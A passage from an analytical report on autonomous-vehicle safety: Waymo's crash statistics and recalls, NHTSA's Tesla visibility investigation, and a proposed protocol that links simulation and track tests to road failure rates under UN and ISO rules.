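| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |

The crash counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The ranges come from the exact Poisson method, which Waymo applies to its own crash rates, and they leave out any uncertainty in the human rate.

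The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault and counts an injury to anyone involved. For serious injuries, Waymo relies on police reports, and it marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. There are so few serious crashes that two more would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

The human baseline covers passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same counties, weighted toward the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo also adjusts the human injury-crash rate upward, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for the other two outcomes, which probably favours the human drivers.

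Errors in the human baseline could change the size of the benefit but are unlikely to explain all of it, because the baseline injury rate would have to be 5.6 times too high. The baseline varies from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's rate is between 0.52 and 0.86 in all five cities. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco but only 65% in Los Angeles.

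The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes account for 88 of its 183 injury crashes. The published totals combine crashes in which the Waymo car was in front with those in which it was behind.

Other researchers can repeat the calculation because Waymo publishes its mileage and the identifiers of the crash reports. The method has also passed peer review in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, which applied it to the first 56.7 million miles. However, Waymo counts that paper among its own safety research.

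Insurance claims provide a partly separate check on Waymo's safety record, because the data come from a different source, though Waymo again took part in the analysis. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found that over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent car models. Hawkins (2026) reported in The Verge that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete.

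### Limited service areas and changing software

The comparison applies to the places and conditions where Waymo operates, and none of the five cities gets much snow. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust the baseline for time of day because it lacks hourly mileage for human drivers.

The company can also keep its cars off the road in bad conditions, while the human baseline still includes crashes in storms. The difference in crash rates therefore partly reflects the company's choice of when to drive, although nobody has measured how much.

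The comparison also excludes freeways, because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. Concerns about how the cars behave there therefore cannot be evaluated from the comparison.

Software updates create another problem, because the 271.3 million miles combine many releases and no single release drove them all. Waymo defends the pooling by arguing that smaller samples would have less statistical power and that recent releases account for most of the miles. The second point is correct. According to NHTSA, the total passed 100 million only in July 2025, so 63% of the miles have been driven since then.

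A bad release can still go unnoticed in the total number of injury crashes. In October 2025, the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. If a faulty release had doubled the injury-crash rate for eight weeks at that mileage, it would have added about 11 crashes to the 183, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison, as Kalra and Paddock's calculation would suggest.

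### The failures behind the recalls

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a recall with NHTSA. Waymo owns its cars and can update them remotely, so its recalls mostly involve new software or limits on where the cars drive. The table lists five recalls from the 12 months to November 2026.

| Failure | Recall filed | Vehicles | Events described | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
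| Passing stopped school buses | 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations | New software, 5–17 November 2025 |
| Driving into flooded roads | 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | 1 | Limits on driving from 20 April; final remedy still in development at filing |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 2 July 2026 | 3,871 | 13 | New software, 16–29 June 2026 |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 | No freeway driving; software still in development |
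| Moving off against an officer's signal | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | 1 collision | New software, mid-September to 6 November 2026 |

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the signals end. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes its cars' failure to do so to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts other road users' movements. The software had long included a feature that stops the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on. Waymo recorded no collisions from this fault.

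The release had presumably passed Waymo's approval process. Each feature had a sensible purpose, but changing one caused a failure in the other. A test of the prediction software alone might even have shown an improvement.

The flood recall followed a single event on 20 April 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed but kept going. Waymo responded the same day by restricting driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This restriction reduces the risk by narrowing the operational design domain, but it does not change how the car responds to deep water.

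The manual-traffic recall, 26E087, followed a collision on 8 May 2026. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes the event from the filing. The car stopped at an intersection when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then briefly hid the officer from its sensors. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle emerging from behind a large obstruction. It needed something like sign memory to retain the officer's command while the officer was hidden.

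In the flood and hand-signal cases, the car detected the hazard or command and initially responded, but then failed to stop or to stay stopped. Better detection scores would not necessarily have prevented either event.

### A low average and a high failure rate

The recalls are consistent with the crash comparison. Suppose human drivers and a driverless fleet each drive 100 million miles and encounter 1,000 closed lanes. Human drivers enter one of these lanes, while the fleet enters 100. In both groups, one entry in 50 injures someone.

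| Injury crashes | In closed lanes | In all other driving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 0.02 | 377 | 377 |
| Driverless fleet | 2 | 65 | 67 |

The fleet is 100 times worse than human drivers at handling closed lanes, yet it has 82% fewer injury crashes overall. Fixing the fault completely would reduce its injury crashes only from 67 to 65. Such a total typically varies by about eight by chance, so researchers could not detect the fault or its repair from the overall rate.

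If closed lanes were ten times as common, the fleet would have 20 injury crashes in them and 85 in total. That is still 77% fewer than human drivers, but this average is a poor guide to the risk for a road worker behind the cones, which depends on how often cars enter the closed lane.

These numbers are invented because the recall filings list failures but not how many closed lanes the cars handled correctly. The filings also include no comparable failure rate for human drivers, so they do not show that Waymo's cars do worse than human drivers in these situations.

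### Did the school-bus fix work?

Waymo finished installing the school-bus software on 17 November 2025, so the periods before and after can be compared. The first reports were ambiguous. Topka (2025), in the 24 November email *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, cited 19 incidents that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented and asked Waymo whether it had developed a fix. School Bus Fleet quotes the district's complaint that five of its incidents came after a reassuring letter from Waymo dated 5 November. But installation only began on 5 November, so some of those cars may still have had the old software.

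The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus in clear, dry weather. Its software sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

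This failure had a different immediate cause from the one in the recall. The car stopped correctly, then moved again because a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. The November update could have worked as intended and still not prevented this, and a simulator test that left out the remote worker would not have revealed the problem. Five human drivers also passed the same bus, which shows why a fair comparison needs a human failure rate.

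In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to investigate whether Waymo's remedy for school bus safety violations was adequate. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

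The timing of the incidents shows that the update was not a complete fix, but it may still have helped. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and roughly 35 school weeks passed between then and the query. If the number of bus encounters per school week stayed the same, an update that prevented 74% of violations would have resulted in equal numbers of violations in the two periods. Waymo was also driving more miles each week in the later period, so most of the incidents could have occurred then even if the update was more effective than that.

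Waymo's figure is stronger evidence of improvement, although not necessarily from the November update. The recall filing lists 12 citations over about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. At that rate, Waymo would have received about 34 during the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and the query, so it is very unlikely to have received none by chance. But if the improvement came only in March, later changes probably contributed more than the November update did. The two statements can both be true, because NHTSA is investigating the November 2025 remedy and Waymo is describing its more recent record.

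Citations also undercount violations. The first known event, on 22 September 2025, did not lead to a citation. Education Week (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that its cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". If that means 3,000, the cars had about 60,000 encounters in those 20 weeks. By the 3/N rule, zero citations would put the upper limit at one citation per 20,000 encounters. If only one violation in ten leads to a citation, the upper limit on violations is one per 2,000 encounters, which would still allow one or two violations a week.

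Waymo may also have reduced citations by keeping its cars away from schools at certain times, as the Austin district had asked. Counts of encounters and violations for each software release would help tell these explanations apart.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars also drove into freeway construction zones both before and after the company tried to fix how they handled closures. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 events in spring 2026. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures, but on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction.

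Waymo restricted freeway driving again and installed new software in June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other freeway hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Freeway service resumed on 25 June, four days before the last cars received the update.

The failures came back in the autumn. The November filing, 26E086, lists eight events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to AutoSpies. None caused a collision or injury. The June update therefore did not solve the problem. It may have reduced the failure rate, but judging that would require knowing how many closures the cars passed.

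The spring events also show why failures in a fleet are not independent. Twelve of the 13 happened on two days, because cars with the same software met the same closures. The 13 events are therefore closer to two or three independent observations. A fleet's crashes could cluster in the same way, which would make confidence intervals that treat each crash as independent too narrow.

"No collision" is also weak evidence about the safety margin. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, a passenger describes a car that sped up in a construction zone in May while police chased it. The filing does not record how close any of the cars came to workers or equipment.

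In November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that three cars had entered closed construction zones in Burlingame on separate occasions. Another had tried to get around a police car that was slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide but continued on city streets.

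Waymo described the two November recalls as standard steps in validating and refining its technology. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* also reports Waymo's claim that its cars outperform comparable human drivers and greatly reduce injuries. The crash data support that claim for surface streets, but they exclude freeways, so they can't address California's concern.

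### Tesla's system in glare, fog and dust

Glare, fog and dust reduce what a camera can detect, so they are examples of distribution shift on real roads. NHTSA has been investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) performs in these conditions since October 2024. It is a driver-assistance system, so the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021, and the system now relies on cameras.

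Separate software should detect when the cameras' view deteriorates and alert the driver early enough to stop. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a stopped vehicle in fog. A driver who takes 2.5 s to react covers 75 m before braking and another 75 m while braking at 6 m/s². If the cameras can detect the vehicle only from 80 m away, an alert at that point leaves 5 m for braking, and the car hits the vehicle at about 29 m/s. The system must therefore warn the driver about the fog before it can detect the vehicle.

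NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, in which the system lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla started work on an update to the detection software in June 2024. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. It would probably not have changed the other six. NHTSA also found that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, so there may have been more than nine crashes.

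In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), the investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles and was still under way in October. The article also reports that a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in California on 13 October and seriously injured two police officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with the system on. The crash can't yet count as a tenth case because investigators had not confirmed that the system was active or that poor visibility played any part.

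In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, NHTSA asked Tesla for measurements that could reveal a shrinking safety margin, including how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and how long it takes to recognise poor visibility and alert the driver. It also asked why Tesla changed one alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. The answers were due on 12 August.

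The letter's request covers monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not in each kind of visibility. Even a complete answer would not give a crash rate for fog or glare, because the nine crashes could have happened over few or many miles in those conditions.

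## Test designs that could link a measured margin to deployment

A fleet's road record would be a better check on its testing if the developer stated in advance how often it expected each kind of failure. The protocol below does this for one claim about braking in heavy rain. Its numbers are invented unless a source is named.

### The claim

Release 8.1 of a driving system is to operate in one named city, on roads with speed limits up to 60 km/h. The developer claims that in rain of 10 to 50 mm an hour, the car stops at least 2 m short of a stationary vehicle in its lane in at least 999 of every 1,000 encounters. An encounter begins when the stationary vehicle is 100 m ahead, whether or not the car has detected it.

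The claim covers one software release because an update can introduce a new fault, as Waymo's did with school buses. The developer also keeps the sensors, tyres and instructions to remote workers unchanged. Before the first run, it records the list of scenarios, the number of runs and the rules for discarding a run. Otherwise it could keep testing until the results looked good, or decide afterwards that a failure didn't count.

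### Rising severity and solvable tests

The simulated tests come in matched sets, like Fail2Drive's matched routes. Within each set, the road, traffic and starting positions stay the same, and only the rain changes. The protocol measures rain in millimetres an hour and grip as the deceleration the tyres allow, instead of using unitless severity levels. The simulated rain has to affect the camera, lidar and tyres together.

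The table shows the margin for a car that reacts in 0.5 s.

| Rain | Braking available | Vehicle detected at | Margin at 15 m/s | Margin at 12 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm/h | 5 m/s² | 60 m | 30.0 m | 39.6 m |
| 20 mm/h | 4 m/s² | 45 m | 9.4 m | 21.0 m |
| 30 mm/h | 3.5 m/s² | 40 m | 0.4 m | 13.4 m |
| 50 mm/h | 3 m/s² | 35 m | −10.0 m | 5.0 m |

The faster car avoids a collision in the first three rows, but it has lost most of its reserve by 20 mm/h and does not meet the claim at 30 mm/h.

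The last column is a solvability check. A car that had slowed to 12 m/s would meet the 2 m threshold even in the heaviest rain, so the faster car crashed because it was driving too fast for the conditions. If no reasonable speed would have met the threshold, for instance because a van pulled out 10 m ahead, the case would belong in a separate count. The developer should choose the reference driver before testing, since the result of the check depends on that choice.

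Tests near the limit of what is solvable are the most informative. Song and colleagues' CCTest method uses braking distance and acceleration to calculate the hardest positions and speeds that a vehicle could still manage. It covers merging, yielding and traffic lights, but the same idea would work for a stationary vehicle in the rain.

### How many matched pairs

Suppose the team runs a set of deliberately hard scenarios, once dry and once in heavy rain, and expects these results:

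| | Passes in rain | Fails in rain |
|---|---|---|
| Passes when dry | 89% | 6% |
| Fails when dry | 2% | 3% |

McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the two verdicts differ. If rain made no difference, a changed verdict would be equally likely to go either way. With b pairs that fail only in rain and c that fail only when dry, the test statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance about 5% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the team needs about this many pairs:

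pairs = (1.96 × √D + 0.84 × √(D − d²))² / d²

D is the share of pairs with different verdicts (0.08) and d is the difference in failure rate (0.04). With these values, the test needs about 390 pairs, or 780 runs. Using separate scenarios for the dry and wet tests would take about 1,280 runs. With 100 pairs, the number in Fail2Drive, eight would be expected to have different verdicts, split six to two. If the failure rates were actually equal, a split at least that uneven would still happen 29% of the time.

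Comparing margins takes far fewer runs than comparing pass/fail verdicts. If rain shortens the margin by 1 m on average and the change varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 3 m, about 71 pairs are enough to detect the change. This is a reason to record distances even when the claim is only about passing or failing.

McNemar's test can't show that rain is harmless, since a study may find no significant difference simply because it is small. Showing that it is harmless still requires an upper limit on the failure rate in rain. The test also assumes that the pairs are independent.

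### The attack test

The developer also makes a separate claim about attacks, with its own threat model. The attacker wants the car to hit a parked van and can fix a printed panel of up to half a square metre to the back of the van. They can buy one of the cars and experiment with it for a month, but they don't know the software's internal parameters.

The testers count an approach as a failure if the vehicle crashes or stops less than 2 m short. They test the whole vehicle because whole-system tests have shown that an attack with a high success rate on single images may cause no failures. They drive at normal speed and repeat the test with a plain van and with a random panel. They design the attack after the developer has finished its defences. Sixty independent approaches without a failure would put the upper limit on the failure rate for the attack panel at about 5%.

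The developer should leave the result out of the predicted failure rate, because nobody knows how many vans will carry such panels. The developer can instead publish a conditional claim that if someone uses this kind of panel, the car fails in at most the stated share of approaches. A different panel that makes the car fail more often than that, within the same limits on the attacker, would refute the claim.

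### How far Safety2Drive gets

Safety2Drive already has many of the parts needed for the simulated stages. Li and colleagues drew 70 test items in six categories from standards and car-safety programmes, and wrote them in a standard scenario format with adjustable settings. The toolbox can add weather, sensor faults and object-level distortions at five levels of severity. The paper counts 20 of these corruptions but names 16 types, some of which apply to both cameras and lidar. The toolbox can also add pixel changes, patches, painted patterns and backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden weakness planted by altering the training data so that a particular trigger later causes an error.

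Combining 70 items with 20 corruptions and five severities gives 7,000 tests before any attacks are added. Li and colleagues ran eight items, with ten versions of each, and used only the middle severity for corruptions. The corruption and attack results are scores for perception software. In the sudden-pedestrian item, for example, snow reduced the YOLOv5 detector's average precision from 0.883 to 0.072, while the lidar detector's score stayed at 0.621. Even in that item, the corruption test measured detection of cars, not of the pedestrian.

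Four complete driving systems ran the same eight items, but without corruptions or attacks. LMDrive, which uses a language model, had the highest average Driving Score, at 63.8, and no infractions. Li and colleagues attribute this to its understanding of the scene. However, LMDrive completed only 2% of the route in both the pedestrian and the cut-in items, so it had no infractions partly because it barely moved in those two. The published experiments don't record the margin of a complete system driving under corruption, which is necessary to test the rain claim.

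### Combining simulated and real tests

The next stage repeats a random sample of the scenarios on a wet test track. Track tests are expensive, so the team needs to learn as much as possible from each one. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with control variates, a statistical method that uses a cheap measurement to reduce the random error in an expensive one.

Let F be the result of a real test and G the simulated result for the same scenario. The team has n such pairs and k further scenarios that it has only simulated. The estimate of the real average is:

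estimate = average of (F − β × G) over the n pairs + average of β × G over the k extra runs

Suppose the car fails in 6 of 200 track runs in the heaviest rain (3.0%) and in 8 of the 200 matching simulations (4.0%), with four scenarios failing in both. In 5,000 further simulations, it fails 2.6% of the time. The track scenarios were apparently harder than average, because their simulated failure rate was also higher than that of the other scenarios. With the best value of β, about 0.47, the estimated failure rate is 3.0 − 0.47 × 4.0 + 0.47 × 2.6, or about 2.3%.

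A constant bias in the simulator does not affect the estimate. If the simulator overstates every margin by 3 m, that error is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. But the method requires both sets of scenarios to come from the same distribution. If the extra simulations contain a larger share of easy scenes, the estimate will be too optimistic.

For independent scenarios and a fixed β, the variance of the estimate is:

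variance = [Var(F) − 2β × Cov(F, G) + β² × Var(G)] / n + β² × Var(G) / k

This is a quadratic in β. Setting its derivative to zero gives the best value:

β = [k / (k + n)] × Cov(F, G) / Var(G)

Substituting this back gives:

variance = [Var(F) / n] × [1 − ρ² × k / (k + n)]

Here ρ is the correlation between F and G. Without simulation, the variance would be Var(F)/n, so the second bracket is the factor that simulation multiplies it by. With unlimited simulation, this factor approaches 1 − ρ², so each real test is worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) real tests without simulation.

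For intersections in nuPlan, Luo and colleagues report a squared correlation of 0.568, so each target test is equivalent to at most 1/0.432, or about 2.3, tests without the added measurements. With 565 pairs and 1,320 extra runs, the largest number they used for this type of scene, it would be equivalent to about 1.7. Both the target measurement and the easier ones come from simulation. The target is nuPlan's closed-loop score, with the Intelligent Driver Model as the planner, and the easier measurements are four open-loop scores. The 2.3 therefore applies to closed-loop simulation and does not show how many road tests a developer could save.

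The table compares it with three other cases. The second row uses the invented table of 1,000 simulated and physical verdicts from the discussion of the reality gap.

| Cheap and expensive measurement | Squared correlation | Most that one expensive test can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot: simulated and real speed error | 0.005 | 1.01 |
| Invented verdicts: simulated and physical pass or fail | 0.18 | 1.2 |
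| nuPlan: open-loop scores and closed-loop score | 0.568 | 2.3 |
| Intersections: simulated and real distance to nearest vehicle | 0.99 | 100 |

The last row does involve real driving. Luo and colleagues reconstructed 138 recorded intersection events, replayed two seconds of each, and let the same driving model continue each one in simulation for eight seconds. Adding 781 more simulations reduced the variance by 82.9%. Without simulation, the same precision would have required 807 real events, nearly six times as many. The gain was well below 100 because there were fewer than six extra simulations for each pair.

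The correlation of 0.995 is less impressive for safety than it looks. The real distances had a standard deviation of about 12 m across events, presumably because some junctions were much busier than others, and a reconstruction reproduces that difference automatically. Even after the best linear correction, this correlation leaves a typical error of about 1.2 m. That error hardly matters for an average distance of 10.6 m, but it could easily change whether an event passes a 2 m threshold.

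Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates averages, not rare worst cases. It can estimate a failure rate if F is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The saving then depends on the correlation between the verdicts, which is low in the invented table.

When the correlation is low, a small neural network can sometimes improve it by learning to predict the real result from the simulated one and the scenario. For the robot, this raised the correlation from 0.07 to 0.62. Luo and colleagues say that achieving the same precision without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests. However, that figure excludes the 50 pairs they used to train the network. With those included, the variance fell by only about 6%.

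### Checking the simulator's failure rate

Zhao and colleagues propose a measure called risk estimation fidelity, which doesn't need matched pairs. It asks whether simulated and real tests give nearly the same failure rate. A simulator meets the standard if:

probability that |simulated estimate − real estimate| < ε is greater than 1 − α

The developer chooses the tolerance ε and the permitted chance of error α in advance. The difference between the estimates comes from sampling error in the simulated tests, sampling error in the real tests, and the simulator's bias. More runs reduce the sampling errors, but only a better simulator reduces the bias.

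In their worked example, a "failure" is a near miss, ε is two percentage points and α is 5%. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The probability that the two rates are within the tolerance is 0.83, so the simulator does not pass. With 102 near misses in 4,000 simulated runs (2.55%), the probability rises to 0.91. Almost all of that increase comes from the higher simulated rate rather than the larger sample, because most of the uncertainty lies in the 500 road scenarios. After the team improves the simulator, it gives 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%) and just passes.

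The developer then runs 50,000 simulations and gets a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% range of 2.69% to 2.98% that applies only to the simulator. Allowing for the tolerance of two points, the road rate could be from about 0.8% to 4.8%, while the 500 road scenarios alone gave a range of 1.8% to 5.0%. The extra simulations can help find faults, but they make the estimate of road risk hardly any more precise.

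The measure can be useless for rare failures. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 500 road scenarios will contain no failures 95% of the time. A simulator in which the car never fails would then match the road sample perfectly. Zhao and colleagues recognise that their normal approximation doesn't work for rare failures and that a small real sample can mislead. They also want evidence about the quality of the physical models, and a new check once the deployed fleet has supplied more data.

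They also note that a missed hazard is much worse than a false alarm. In the first comparison, nearly all of the 17% chance of falling outside the tolerance came from the road being more dangerous than the simulator, so a one-sided limit would suit a safety claim better. Equal totals can come from different failures, so the protocol also keeps the scenario-by-scenario table of verdicts.

### A prediction that the road can refute

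The developer now weights the failure rate for each level of rain by how often the cars will meet it.

| Rain | Share of encounters | Predicted failures per 10,000 | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 mm/h | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 20–30 mm/h | 9% | 20 | 1.8 |
| 30–50 mm/h | 1% | 230 | 2.3 |
| All heavy rain | 100% | | 5.0 |

The predicted rate is 5 failures per 10,000 encounters, half of what the claim allows. Nearly half of these failures come from the last 1% of encounters. The failure rate in that band, estimated from the 200 track runs and the simulations, is 2.3%, with a 95% range of about two percentage points either way. Over 20,000 encounters, the developer should expect 10 failures, with a range of about 3 to 17 due to chance and uncertainty in that band's failure rate.

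Before release, the developer publishes the rates in the table, the range and the number of encounters after which it will compare them with the record. Afterwards, it applies the rates to the rain that actually fell, so that a wet winter doesn't count against the tests. The possible results over 20,000 encounters, if the rain was as expected, are:

| Failures on the road | Conclusion |
|---|---|
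| Fewer than 3 | The tests overstated the risk |
| 3 to 12 | The prediction held, and the claim has support at 95% confidence |
| 13 to 17 | The prediction held, but the claim remains unproven |
| 18 to 28 | The prediction failed, and the claim remains unproven |
| 29 or more | The prediction failed, and so did the claim |

The fourth row shows why a developer should publish a prediction as well as a pass threshold. Twenty failures would be compatible with the claim, but they would show that the tests had underestimated the risk, so the same methods would deserve less trust for the next release. A developer could avoid that result by predicting "between 0 and 100 failures", so an assessor should reject any range so wide that no plausible result could fall outside it.

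The road comparison is most valuable in light rain. Two hundred track runs without a failure would only bound the failure rate there at 1.5%, far above the predicted 0.01%, so the prediction depends almost entirely on the simulator. If the true rate were ten times the predicted one, the overall rate would be 13 per 10,000 and the claim would be false, even though every track test had passed.

The fleet has to record every encounter, including uneventful ones, and the distance at which each car stopped. The developer should use a second source, such as a separate sensor or a sample of reviewed video, to check for vehicles that the car never detected. The ranges above will be too narrow if failures cluster in a single storm or at a single junction. Stopping the fleet after an early crash is still right, but the developer should then report the comparison as incomplete, not as a success.

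### What UN rules and ISO standards require

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations approved two sets of rules for automated driving with the same technical basis. One, a global technical regulation, is a template for national rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the United States, China and the EU among those that voted for it on 24 June. The other, a UN Regulation, will bind the countries that apply it. UN News predicted in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) that this regulation would enter into force in about a month. But in a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object, so it was still not in force in early December. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

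The rules do not prescribe a fixed set of tests. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the drafts, manufacturers must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They do this with an audited safety management system and a safety case, supported by simulation, track tests and road tests. Three requirements bear directly on the protocol:

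- **Simulation:** Test environments must meet credibility criteria. An amendment from June, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, requires manufacturers to document what each simulation toolchain covers and where its limits are.
- **Scenarios:** Regulators audit the manufacturer's analysis to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions.
- **After release:** Manufacturers must monitor performance and report significant safety events. Vehicles must also carry a system that stores safety-relevant data.

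Unforeseen scenarios are harder to regulate, because nobody can audit a list of them. ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without a malfunction, divides scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers who follow it look for unknown hazardous scenarios, argue that the risk from those that remain is acceptable, and keep watching for new hazards after release. In the protocol, a road failure rate above the predicted range would suggest that the tests had missed something.

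A separate ISO standard, at the final-draft stage, sets out how to assess a virtual test environment as a whole. It doesn't cover the validation of individual sensor or vehicle models, so a developer would need other evidence that its simulated tyres lose the right amount of grip. France's report from a UN workshop in May, GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026), lists uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels among the points regulators still need to agree on before virtual testing can extend to other vehicle rules.

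The protocol would fit within a safety case, but neither UN News nor Inside Global Tech mentions a duty to publish predicted failure rates. In-service reports show whether a fleet is causing harm, but without a predicted rate to compare them with, they are much less useful for checking whether the manufacturer's simulator deserved the credibility it received.

### Cost, secrecy and training for the test

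Track tests would probably be the main cost. Suppose each one costs as much as 1,000 simulations and the budget would pay for 100 track tests alone. Luo and colleagues give a formula for dividing such a budget between the two. If the correlation between simulated and real results is 0.9, the best plan is 94 track tests and about 5,900 extra simulations, which is as informative as 464 track tests. If the correlation is 0.42, as in the invented verdict table, the best plan is only as informative as 118 track tests. A developer should therefore run a small paired trial to estimate the correlation before paying for a large simulation campaign.

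Frequent updates add to the work, because each release needs new evidence. In the study by Song and colleagues, the carmaker's engineers rated the importance of how to reuse safety evidence across updates at 3.8 out of 5 on average. One method reviewed in the study, CoCoMagic, runs the old and new versions on the same scenarios and searches for cases where their behaviour differs most. This could show where an update needs new track tests, but it can't prove that everything else is unchanged. The full protocol is probably practical only for a few claims about serious hazards.

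Companies will also object to publishing failure rates and test scenarios. An independent laboratory could hold the details, while the company publishes the claim, the predicted range, and a digital fingerprint of the software and the sealed prediction, so that anyone could later check that neither had changed. This protects trade secrets, but the public would have to trust the laboratory's judgement of the scenarios, so a regulator should be able to inspect the scenarios too. The predicted range and the final count should both be public so that outsiders can tell whether the prediction failed.

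If a test is fully public, however, developers can train for it without improving ordinary driving, as happened with the artificial pushes in the study of turns in reconstructed scenes. The laboratory could publish the scenario types and scoring code but draw new, hidden scenarios for each release, then compare the system's results on old and new scenarios of equal difficulty. A much better score on the old ones would suggest that the developer had trained for the test.

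Hidden scenarios make results harder to reproduce, so the laboratory should publish each set after using it. It should also limit how many versions a company can submit and give detailed failure reports only after the final result. Withholding those reports delays repairs, so if a test finds a serious fault, the laboratory should end it immediately and give the company the details. The repaired version would then need new scenarios.
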